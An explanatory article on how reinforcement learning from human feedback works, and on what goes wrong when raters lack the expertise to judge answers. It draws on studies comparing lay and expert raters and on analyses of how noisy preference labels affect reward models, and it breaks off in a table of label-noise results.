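# Reinforcement learning from human feedback when raters cannot judge the outputs

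## How human ratings become the target of training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or a good tone. Raters, the people a developer pays or asks to judge outputs, compare the model's answers. A second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its predictions become the score that the first model is trained to raise. OpenAI established the standard method with its InstructGPT model in 2022, and ChatGPT made it famous later that year. The method depends on raters who can tell which answer is better, and many can't when the question is about cardiology or contract law.

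In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that Google had changed its instructions to the contractors who rate answers from Gemini, its AI assistant. The contractors, who worked for the outsourcing company GlobalLogic, had been allowed to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to rate, in coding or mathematics for example. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the new instruction: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters now had to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they didn't know the field. According to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*, they could still skip a task if the prompt or response was completely missing, or if it contained harmful content that required special consent forms. One contractor objected that the purpose of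 skipping had been to let someone better qualified take the task.

Google told Engadget that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and that, in aggregate, they help the company measure how well its systems work. It also pointed out that raters comment on style and format, so someone with no medical training can still usefully report that an answer is badly laid out. If Google's account is right, non-expert ratings did not go straight into training in this case. But Google presumably also uses the measurements to decide which version of a system to keep, so the ratings would still influence selection, though more slowly than direct training would.

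### From two answers to a trained model

Suppose a user who takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, is prescribed the antibiotic clarithromycin and asks whether it is safe to take both. The model produces two answers. Answer A is short and blunt. It tells the user not to combine them, because the antibiotic blocks the enzyme that clears simvastatin and the build-up can destroy muscle tissue, and to call the prescriber about another antibiotic or a pause in the statin. Answer B is longer, kind and neatly formatted. It reassures the user that the two drugs act on different parts of the body and suggests taking them a few hours apart. Answer A is right, and spacing the doses doesn't prevent the dangerous build-up.

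*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a pipeline that starts from a model with some prior training in answering questions rather than just continuing text. A rater compares two answers side by side and marks one as better, and this choice is recorded as a preference label. Some interfaces offer finer grades. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Training then reduced the grades to a plain choice, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one. The label is also purely relative, so one answer is recorded as "chosen" even when both are wrong.

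Lambert's reason for asking raters to compare answers is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. That's surely true of a poem, but it's doubtful for the drug question, because the rater has to know about the enzyme or look it up, which is most of the work of writing answer A.

The developer next fits a reward model to the labels. This is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, r. The standard way to fit it uses the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

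P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When outputs A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher than B, and to 88% if A scores two points higher. Adding ten to every score doesn't change these predictions because they depend only on the difference between scores, so a score of 7 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

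Developers fit the reward model by minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the labels. This loss is large when the rejected answer has the higher score, but it has no term for whether either answer is true. If seven raters in ten choose B, the best fit on this pair alone scores B higher by ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, whether or not its pharmacology is correct. The loss also has no term for a rater's note about not knowing the field, so a developer who wants such notes to affect training has to drop those labels or give them less weight.

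Last comes reinforcement learning. The model in training is now the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. InstructGPT used prompts on the order of tens of thousands for this, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. The objective is:

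maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer drawn from the policy π, and π_ref is the policy before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over answers drawn from π, and it equals zero when the two distributions match. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement.

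Lambert derives the exact solution to this problem, a policy that gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose that for the drug question, the starting policy gives answers A and B equally often, and B's reward is 0.85 higher. With β at 1, the optimal policy gives B 70% of the time, matching the proportion of raters who preferred it. With β at 0.1, the odds in favour of B rise to nearly 5,000 to 1, so the model almost always gives B even though the raters were split. The penalty restrains movement towards good and bad answers alike.

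Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use the same reward model. The developer draws n answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. This leaves the underlying model unchanged, though one can still compute a KL divergence between the selected answers and the answers the model would normally give. Selection can favor high-scoring answers as strongly as training does. If half of the model's answers resemble B, and the reward model always scores those higher, then drawing four and keeping the best returns the dangerous advice 15 times out of 16. Rejection sampling also fine-tunes the model on the selected answers.

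Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that trains the policy directly on the preference labels. This simplifies training, but the labels still contain the raters' mistakes.

### The target, the judgement and the score

The intended target is the quality the developer wants, whether or not raters can see it. For the drug question, that is roughly whether the answer would harm a patient who followed it, and A is clearly better. The rater's judgement is whichever answer the rater marks as better, and a rater who knows no pharmacology may well mark B. The reward model's score is a number it computes from the text. Developers call this score the proxy reward because training uses it in place of the intended target.

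Ratings can differ from what the developer wants to measure because raters lack knowledge, but also because of the instructions they are given. A rater who follows Gemini's newer rule exactly will assess the parts of each answer that a layperson can understand, which are the tone, the layout and the apparent thoroughness. Answer B is better on all three. If the developer treats the rating as a measure of medical quality, that is the developer's mistake, since the rater followed the rule.

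The reward model's score can also differ from the rater's judgement. The model has to generalise from limited labels to answers that nobody has rated, and Lambert lists several biases it can learn in doing so, among them favouring length, certain formatting and agreement with the user. So even if a pharmacist labels this pair correctly, the reward model may still score B higher because long, friendly, tidy answers were preferred elsewhere in the data. Conversely, one careless vote for B does little damage if the raters of similar questions were mostly right.

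Developers often report how well a reward model predicts preference labels held back from its training. High accuracy means the score tracks raters' judgement, but the test doesn't measure whether that judgement tracks the target. A reward model that predicts raters' mistakes perfectly will do very well on it. Once the policy is trained to raise the score, it also produces answers unlike any that raters compared, and the score can drift further from the target.

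### Why a rater picks the wrong answer

"The rater got it wrong" covers at least four situations, and a fix for one is often useless for another.

The Gemini contractor complained of lacking expertise, and the obvious fix, which the contractor also had in mind, is to give the task to someone who knows the subject. Adding more raters who lack the same expertise won't help. Majority voting improves accuracy when each rater is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. If eleven raters each independently have a 30% chance of recognizing that A is correct, the majority is right only about 8% of the time, compared with 30% for a single rater.

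Ratings can look the same in the data whether raters lack time or expertise. Contractors reviewed answers from Google's assistant, then called Bard, at "breakneck speeds" for as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which drew on interviews by Bloomberg. Even a pharmacist might choose the tidier of two answers if given only ninety seconds to compare them. Hiring better-qualified raters without giving them more time would waste most of the money.

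A rater can also lack information. Whether pausing the statin is sensible depends on the patient's heart history, which isn't in the prompt, and a rater without a drug reference can't check the claim about the enzyme. The remedy is to supply the facts or the reference. The Gemini rules still allowed skipping for a missing prompt but no longer for missing knowledge, which is a little odd because either one can leave a rater unable to judge the output.

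Raters also differ in their values, and these differences aren't errors. Two pharmacists can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the answer should forbid the combination outright or explain the risk and leave the patient to discuss it with a doctor. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers rarely decide what role their raters should play. Raters may be extending the developer's own judgement to new cases, as with InstructGPT, which OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning to their own preferences. They may be supplying evidence about some fact. Or they may have a kind of authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave.

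If ratings are evidence about facts, Coyne would choose raters for their knowledge and treat agreement among them as a good sign. If ratings express the public's preferences, the raters should be representative of the public. Low agreement is then not a defect, and removing dissenters would spoil the data, because disagreement is part of what the developer set out to measure. Coyne also blames vague instructions for some of the disagreement. InstructGPT's raters had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whose idea of harmless they should apply.

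Coyne advises splitting a rating into separate dimensions and designing each one for its purpose. For the drug question, pharmacists would rate safety and a broad sample of patients would rate tone. This seems right, but ten raters with the same gap in their knowledge will agree on B, and an observer could not tell their agreement from agreement among experts.

### Where human ratings remain in use

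RLHF is now one of several training stages. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check an answer automatically, for example against a known solution, and train on the result. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this approach and its extension to open-ended tasks through rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. An AI judge applies the criteria one by one, and a formula combines the marks into a score. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and preference labels as the two dominant forms of supervision where automatic checks don't exist.

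Published recipes mix these methods. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs and then about 10,000 prompts with automatic checks. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model at length on checkable reasoning problems, then used preference reward models again in a final stage for general questions. So automatic checks have replaced human ratings on many of the tasks where a rater's mistake would have been easy to catch, but less so on tasks with no answer key.

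AI judges can also do that work. Lambert puts the price of a human preference label at a dollar or more, and an AI judge's at under a cent. Companies still use human data and regard it as a serious advantage, though the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models isn't public. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data is less noisy but more biased. This understates human bias on questions like the drug interaction, because raters who all lack the same knowledge will tend to make the same mistakes, and adding more of them doesn't remove that bias.

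Company documents confirm that people still do this work. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks technology companies' terms and policies, reproduces a passage from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card in which Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the ways outside workers help improve its models. For Google, The Nation (2025) reports one estimate of up to 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors, but the figure doesn't separate training from evaluation. The Nation also reports that some GlobalLogic staff work on Gemini.

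However, the industry is moving from generalist raters to people with field expertise or postgraduate degrees, according to a June 2026 Business Insider report, *Inside the unseen operation to turbocharge Claude Code*. The report describes contractors with software engineering backgrounds who compared code from two unnamed models and chose the version they preferred, following guidelines from Snorkel, a data-labelling company. Using engineers addresses the expertise problem, at least for code, but it doesn't give them more time per comparison, and the guidelines still define what "better" means.

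## Testing whether raters can judge the outputs

To find out whether raters can judge the outputs, a developer has to show the same outputs to people who know the subject and compare their verdicts with the raters'. Agreement among the raters is not enough, because raters with the same gap in their knowledge will agree with one another.

Reliability is how closely ratings agree with one another, either across raters or when one rater repeats the task. Validity is how closely ratings match what they are meant to measure. A developer who knows nothing about the subject can measure reliability, but measuring validity requires someone who knows the subject.

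### Running the test

The developer first builds an answer key. It samples prompts in the subjects that users ask about and takes pairs of answers from the current model, so that the test resembles the real work. People qualified in the relevant subject then judge each pair, with access to reference books and no time limit. The drug question, for example, calls for a pharmacist or a physician who prescribes statins, rather than a radiologist. Each expert works alone, and the developer records every individual verdict, including "can't tell", because the majority verdict alone doesn't show how close the vote was. The developer keeps this collection, called an expert audit set, out of training so that it can serve as a check later.

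Experts shouldn't know who or what wrote the answers they rate. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had physicians rate 150 answers from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, alongside doctors' answers to the same questions. Six physicians who didn't know the source rated the two sets of answers about equally. Three who did know rated the AI answers significantly lower on accuracy, strength and completeness.

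The developer then adds the same pairs to the ordinary raters' queue, with the usual interface, instructions and time limit. Raters shouldn't see the experts' verdicts or know which items belong to the test, because they may read more carefully than usual if they recognize a test item.

An overall accuracy figure can hide topics that raters cannot judge. If 70% of the test is about cooking and 30% about drug interactions, raters who get 95% of the first and 45% of the second right will score 80% overall, even though they do worse than random guessing on drug interactions. The developer should therefore break accuracy down by topic, and also by difficulty. Difficulty can be graded by how long the experts took or how much they agreed, but grading it by how often the raters were wrong would be circular.

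Each subject also needs a large enough sample of its own. If raters' true accuracy is 60%, the accuracy measured on 100 pairs will be within about 10 points of that 95% of the time. With 20 pairs, the margin is about 21 points, which is too wide to distinguish moderately skilled raters from raters who are guessing.

In some checks, raters answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a response contains a dangerous claim. If 5% of responses do, a rater who approves everything is 95% accurate but catches none of them. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately avoids this problem. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous responses that raters catch, and specificity is the share of safe responses that they approve.

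To measure consistency, each rater sees some items again a few weeks later, half of them with the two answers swapped. A rater who always picks the answer on the left will repeat their earlier choice on every item shown in the original order and on none of the swapped ones. A rater who guesses at random between two answers will repeat their choice about half the time, so 50% is the baseline for guessing.

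Several experts should judge each pair of outputs, or at least a good portion of the pairs if money is short. A rater's accuracy means little on a pair that the experts disagree about, because some of them will agree with the rater whichever answer the rater picks.

### Why agreement proves so little

Suppose each rater independently picks the better of two answers with probability p. Two raters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 82% whether raters are right 90% of the time or wrong 90% of the time. An agreement rate therefore can't distinguish good raters from bad ones, even under the generous assumption that their mistakes are independent.

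Random rating errors are independent across raters and outputs, so they average out as the developer collects more labels. But raters often make shared rating errors, which are mistakes that many of them make in the same direction, and collecting more labels doesn't remove these.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found almost no correlation between expert and crowdworker ratings in SummEval, a public collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Across the four qualities, the correlation between the two groups' average scores ranged from 0.006 to 0.072. Yet for coherence, the reliability of the average score was 0.83 for the crowdworkers and 0.79 for the experts, where 1 is perfect.

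Adding more crowdworkers would barely have improved the crowd's correlation with the experts. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k raters is R_k = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁), where R₁ is the reliability of a single rater. For the crowd's coherence ratings, R₁ was 0.493, so the average of five raters has a reliability of 0.83, and the average of fifty would have a reliability of 0.98. Removing all of the crowd's random error would raise its correlation with the experts from 0.040 to about 0.044.

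Narayanan found that the source article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, while the system that wrote the summary accounted for only about 1%, no more than expected by chance. For the experts, the system accounted for 18% to 34%. Perhaps the crowdworkers were partly rating the news story. Narayanan doesn't identify the cause, and the experts also rated in two rounds and could see one another's scores in the second, while the crowdworkers rated once.

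A developer who chose raters by their agreement, and looked only at the experts' first round, would have hired the crowd. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the crowd scored 0.49 and the experts 0.41 in their first round. The experts reached 0.71 in the second round, after seeing each other's work.

These results don't prove that the experts were right, but Narayanan offers some indirect support by scoring the summaries with six AI judges of increasing size. Average agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest judge to 0.55 for the largest, while agreement with the crowd never exceeded 0.06. A similar comparison in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) supports the experts a little less. The crowd's median rating again tracked the experts' ratings poorly, and it didn't separate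 the four qualities. But both AI judges also disagreed with the experts on fluency, so expert ratings can be reliable for one quality and doubtful for another.

Raters who can't see a difference between two answers, or don't understand either one, may default to calling a tie. If they all do, agreement will look excellent. In *BayesJudge* (2026), a statistical analysis of rater mistakes, crowdworkers converged on calling pairs equal, while experts spread their disagreements more widely. Developers should therefore count ties separately and check how many fall on pairs where experts saw a clear winner.

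### What lay raters catch and miss

GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, designed to be hard to answer with a web search. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the relevant field got 34% right, despite averaging more than half an hour of unrestricted web access. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. People who held or were pursuing doctorates in the field got 65%.

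The questions were meant to be too hard for outsiders, so 34% isn't a typical accuracy for lay raters. Answering a question also differs from comparing two answers to it, because a rater comparing answers can read the arguments for each. Still, the result suggests that the popular remedy of giving raters more time and a search engine may do very little when they can't tell which search result applies. The experts were only 65% accurate, so an answer key built from one expert per question would contain many mistakes. The experts later judged some of the questions to be flawed.

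Medical answers are closer to what raters see. Four physicians in a study by Shekar and colleagues sorted GPT-3's answers into high and low accuracy. In one experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten answers from a mixture of these and doctors' answers, without knowing the source, and said whether each was valid. They accepted 95% of the high-accuracy answers, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. They therefore caught 13% of the low-accuracy answers and wrongly rejected 5% of the high-accuracy ones.

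"Low accuracy" here covered a wide range. Each physician marked an answer as accurate, maybe accurate or inaccurate, and one "accurate" with three "maybes" was enough to put it in the low group. The key may also be too harsh, because three of the four physicians who made it also supplied the ratings for the non-blind comparison, in which AI answers did badly. The study, which *NEJM AI* published in 2025, therefore shows that lay raters failed to notice doubts that physicians had, not that they accepted 87% of flatly wrong advice. GPT-3 is so old that its error rate isn't evidence about current models, but the finding about lay raters probably still applies, because newer models write at least as fluently.

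In another of the study's experiments, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and their confidence was around 3.9 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Rules like Google's, under which raters add a note when they find a prompt too specialised, depend on raters noticing when they can't judge an answer. This result suggests they may not, although identifying an author is a different task from spotting an error.

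*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a small comparison of newer systems, in which five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 medical questions from Reddit. The physicians gave the three systems clearly different ratings and put ChatGPT first on accuracy, while the lay people rated all three about equally. Some of this gap may come from the groups' different criteria. Physicians scored qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while lay people scored trustworthiness, ease of understanding and how easy the advice was to act on.

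Lay people tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians scored them higher for accuracy and completeness. This is more worrying than the overall gap, because raters who reward answers they can follow would then favor less accurate ones. The result for Gemini was better, since lay people trusted its answers more when physicians scored them higher for accuracy.

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), the best-designed of these comparisons, concerns emotional support. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 replied to Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice, answering each post once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The paper distinguishes three behaviours: soothing, which comforts the user; reframing, which offers another way to see the situation; and endorsing, which agrees with the user's account of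 what happened and who is to blame. Endorsing is sometimes fair, but it may entrench a mistaken grievance.

Ninety-four American adults each read one post and its three replies and marked the behaviours they saw, which gave about three ratings per reply. Two clinically trained raters independently coded 60 of the 90 replies without knowing which instruction had produced them. A behaviour counted as present only if both raters marked it, and as absent only if neither did.

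| Behaviour | Sensitivity of lay majority | Specificity of lay majority | Reliability of one lay rater | Agreement between the two experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 86% | 59% | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Reframe | 67% | 80% | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Endorse | 60% | 86% | 0.08 | 0.40 |

The reliability column shows the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. The last column shows Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

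The lay majority missed 12 of the 30 endorsements that both experts had seen. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The experts' agreement with each other on endorsement was also modest, though counting only the cases where they agreed should have left the clearer ones. Before collecting the data, Chi and colleagues had preregistered two predictions, one about the order of reliability across the three behaviours and the other that the friend and the therapist would get equal helpfulness ratings. Both held, but the sensitivity figures weren't among the predictions.

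The helpfulness result matters most for RLHF. Across the full set of replies, the friend endorsed more and reframed less than the therapist, yet lay raters gave the friend 2.87 and the therapist 2.78 for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. These raters had a rubric that defined endorsement. A rater who only picks the better answer has less reason to look for it, so preference labels from such raters would probably contain almost no information about endorsement.

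### Why a stable ranking says little about single labels

Raters' individual mistakes might not matter if the better model still comes out ahead. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested this on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged every pair. The experts disagreed with each other about half the time, so Jha focused on the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other. This avoided the need for an arbitrary tie-breaking rule.

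The two groups named opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Counting the pairs that only one group called a tie, they gave different labels on 23.6%. Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum because unanimous pairs are presumably easier to judge. But both groups ranked the six models in the same order. Jha got much the same result from a second dataset, MT-Bench, where two groups of raters named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons and again produced the same ranking.

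Suppose experts say that model X beats model Y in 600 of 1,000 comparisons. A crowd that reverses 92 of the experts' verdicts, 46 in each direction, will also give X 600 wins, so the ranking won't change. But a reward model trains on the individual labels, so the cancellation in the total doesn't help it.

The models' ranking stayed the same when crowdworkers replaced experts, but this was partly luck. The switch moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, and two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates that this pair had a 38% chance of trading places. Resampling the comparisons changed the order of at least one pair in 28% of trials. If ten models shared the same range of win rates, the chance of at least one pair changing order would be 86%, and with twenty models it would be close to certain.

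In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators assess top machine translation systems with the whole document in view. The translators' ranking differed substantially from the one crowdworkers had produced and, unlike the crowdworkers' ranking, clearly favoured human translations over machine ones.

Jha's data don't show which group was right in MultiPref, because nobody built an independent answer key. The groups disagreed about as often when the two models were far apart in quality as when they were close, so a developer can't find doubtful labels just by rechecking comparisons between closely matched models.

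### When the experts disagree

All of this treats expert judgement as the standard. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to invented mental-health messages. After a 90-minute joint training session, they scored each answer on eight five-point scales without knowing which model had written it. Their agreement, measured by the single-rater intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the scales. By a common convention, anything under 0.40 is poor.

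The psychiatrists disagreed most on topics where a bad answer could do the most damage. According to the paper's summary, suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, but hallucinations ranked first in its detailed figures. Ratings deviated from one another by an average of 0.602 points for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, and 0.566 for self-harm. Answers about attention deficit disorder had the lowest average deviation, at 0.461.

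An ICC also drops when all the answers are of similar quality, because raters then have little real difference to detect. The average deviation of about half a point on a five-point scale seems small, but the differences were systematic. On the scale for "boundaries", which covers how clearly an answer states the limits of an AI, one psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers. These included 163 of the 170 answers that a colleague gave a 4.

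In interviews afterwards, the strict rater wanted the answer to remind the user explicitly that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The lenient rater was satisfied if the answer didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging their scores of 2 and 4 gives a 3, which neither rater would have thought right.

Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values, which seems too strong for the boundaries scale. A developer could decide whether answers must carry an explicit reminder and write that into the instructions, which would probably close much of the gap. How directive to be with someone who is suicidal is a harder question, and no wording of a rubric will settle it. Three raters are too few to show how common each outlook is among psychiatrists, but their disagreement does show that hiring experts doesn't guarantee a single training target.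 Most major RLHF papers wouldn't reveal this kind of disagreement, because they report no agreement statistics, according to a review that Jafari and colleagues cite.

Expert disagreement can also mean that a task is hard. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports, and any two of them agreed 58% of the time. The formula above gives this rate if each expert independently has a 70% chance of picking the better report. A majority of five such experts would be right about 84% of the time, so their ratings would be well worth collecting. But the experts would also agree 58% of the time if neither report were better and they shared a slight preference for one style. Agreement rates alone couldn't distinguish these explanations, even with a thousand pairs of reports instead of the study's ten. That would require repeat ratings and the experts'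 reasons.

### Labels with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise the more basic doubt that some ratings may not express any preference. They borrow the idea of a non-attitude from survey research, where it means an answer from someone who has no opinion but gives one when asked. In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

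Besides non-attitudes, the researchers distinguish constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever feature stands out, and artefacts of the task, such as a rater not reading the answer. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it first looked balanced and then evasive. The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where someone rated an identical exchange with the same model at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They had selected these cases for inconsistency, so the proportions don't show how common bad labels are in preference data generally.

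Wording also affected ratings in a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful a prompt was from 0 to 100. When two prompts meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version.

Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, and the majority's harm classification flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent raters had rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the consistent raters did, so the difference wasn't just random noise.

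This shows that the choice of raters changes the answer on nearly one prompt in five, but not that the filtered answer is better. A rater who scores every prompt at 100 is perfectly consistent, and one who stays near the top of the scale has little room to vary, which might explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether such filtering improves a reward model. They also found that demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't screen for it at recruitment and has to repeat items instead.

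### Telling ignorance, instability and disagreement apart

You can't tell from a single label why a rater chose it. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the raters, and separates systematic from random variation. Someone running a rating operation would benefit from knowing how each cause would affect the results of the test described above.

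| What the data show | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| A rater repeats the same label, and the experts agree on the opposite one | Ignorance, or a different reading of the instructions | Supply the missing fact and ask again |
| A rater's label changes when the item comes back, or when the wording or order changes | No settled judgement, or inattention | Allow more time, and include some items with an obvious answer |
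| Each expert repeats the same label, but the experts contradict one another | Different standards or values | Ask for reasons and have the experts assess each other's |
| Experts change their own labels | The item is too hard or lacks information | Add context, or leave it out of the accuracy score |

Repeating items won't separate the two causes in the first row because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and one who takes it to mean "supportive" can both be completely consistent. A direct test with the drug question is to tell the rater about the enzyme, show the reference, and ask for the comparison again. A rater who switches to answer A lacked the fact, while one who accepts the fact but still prefers B because A sounds curt has a different idea of what the rating is for. Some people will switch because the new information felt like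 a hint, so a control group should get a true but irrelevant fact about the same drugs.

Raters' written reasons also help identify mistaken labels. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four people to label 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and to explain each label in one sentence. At least a month later, each person read everyone's explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and said which made sense. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had chosen it still thought their own explanation made sense.

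People rejected about 11% of their own explanations. Dropping those raised agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50, and keeping only the explanations that most of the other three raters accepted raised it to 0.69. Even then, the average item kept 1.28 labels, so some of the disagreement was legitimate. The method is good at finding slips and misreadings, but it won't find ignorance by itself. A rater who has never heard of the enzyme will approve their old defence of answer B again a month later, and so will colleagues who don't know the enzyme either. For specialist subjects, at least some of the people who check the explanations have to be experts.

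Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to cause most of the disagreement in ordinary preference data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that raters disagreed on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, a similar dataset from Nvidia. They read a sample of these pairs and attributed 38% and 44% of the disagreements, respectively, at least partly to length, and roughly a fifth in each dataset to vague prompts. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%. However, the sample contained only disagreements, so it excluded pairs on which every rater made the same mistake. A developer who reviews only contested labels will miss those pairs too, so the expert check has to include a random sample of unanimous ones.

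## What a reward model learns from mistaken ratings

Two groups of raters can make the same number of mistakes and produce very different reward models. If the mistakes are scattered at random, the differences between the model's scores shrink, but the scores mostly keep the right order. If most raters make the same mistake about some kind of question, the model learns that mistake.

### Random errors shrink the score gap

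Suppose 90% of competent judges would prefer answer A to answer B, and call this share p. Suppose also that each recorded label has a probability e of coming out reversed, whatever the answers contain. A label can favour A because the judgement favoured A and the label stayed as it was, or because the judgement favoured B and the label flipped. Adding the two gives the share of labels that favour A:

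p′ = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

When p is 0.9 and e is 0.3, p′ is 0.66. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a share p into a score gap of ln(p/(1 − p)), so the gap falls from about 2.20 to 0.66. The gap remains positive, so the reward model still ranks A above B.

The same equation can be written as p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). Random flips multiply the distance from an even split by 1 − 2e. The two answers therefore keep their order when the flip rate e is below one half, tie when it is exactly one half, and swap order when it is higher.

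Flipped ratings shrink the score gap most when the preference is strong. If 99% of judges would prefer answer A to answer B, the gap is 4.60 with no flipped ratings but 0.83 when 30% are flipped. No gap can exceed 0.85 at that flip rate. An answer that nearly every judge would reject as dangerous therefore gets a score only slightly lower than one that 90% would reject as clumsy.

Careless rating has the same effect. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a rater who judges some items carefully and picks at random on the rest. Half of the random picks match the careful choice, so a rater who is careless on 40% of items has a flip rate of 20%.

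These figures are for unlimited labels, and a weaker signal is harder to detect when labels are limited. In the 90% example, three clean labels are enough to give A the majority at least 95% of the time, but at a flip rate of 30%, about 25 labels are needed. Preference datasets rarely have that many labels per pair, so the reward model has to combine evidence from similar pairs. If a dataset has only five comparisons about drug interactions, and the preferred answer happens to have bullet points in four of them, the model may learn to reward bullet points.

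A reward model trained on meaningless labels can still learn a consistent pattern. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes training reward models on HH-RLHF, a public set of preference comparisons from Anthropic, after randomly swapping some of the "chosen" and "rejected" labels. With half of the labels swapped, they no longer held any information about quality, but the resulting scores still ordered the answers by length.

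### Adding noise on purpose

The swapping experiment also tested lower rates. A reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, stayed above 61% accuracy with up to 30% of labels swapped and fell to chance only at 50%. The average score gap was more sensitive, halving at a swap rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for the larger Gemma-2-2B. A developer who tracks only accuracy could therefore miss a lot of noise in the labels.

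Under the formula above, if a model exactly matched the share of labels on each pair, every score gap would halve at a swap rate of 25% or less. The DeBERTa result fits this prediction, so it is a little odd that the Gemma result doesn't. Perhaps the larger model memorised individual labels, which would keep its scores far apart even when the evidence was mixed.

In the HelpSteer2 dataset, raters grade how much better one answer is than another. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replaced labels in this dataset with random ones and trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model on it. They tested the model on RewardBench, a standard benchmark on which guessing scores about 0.50.

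| Labels replaced at random | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.532 |

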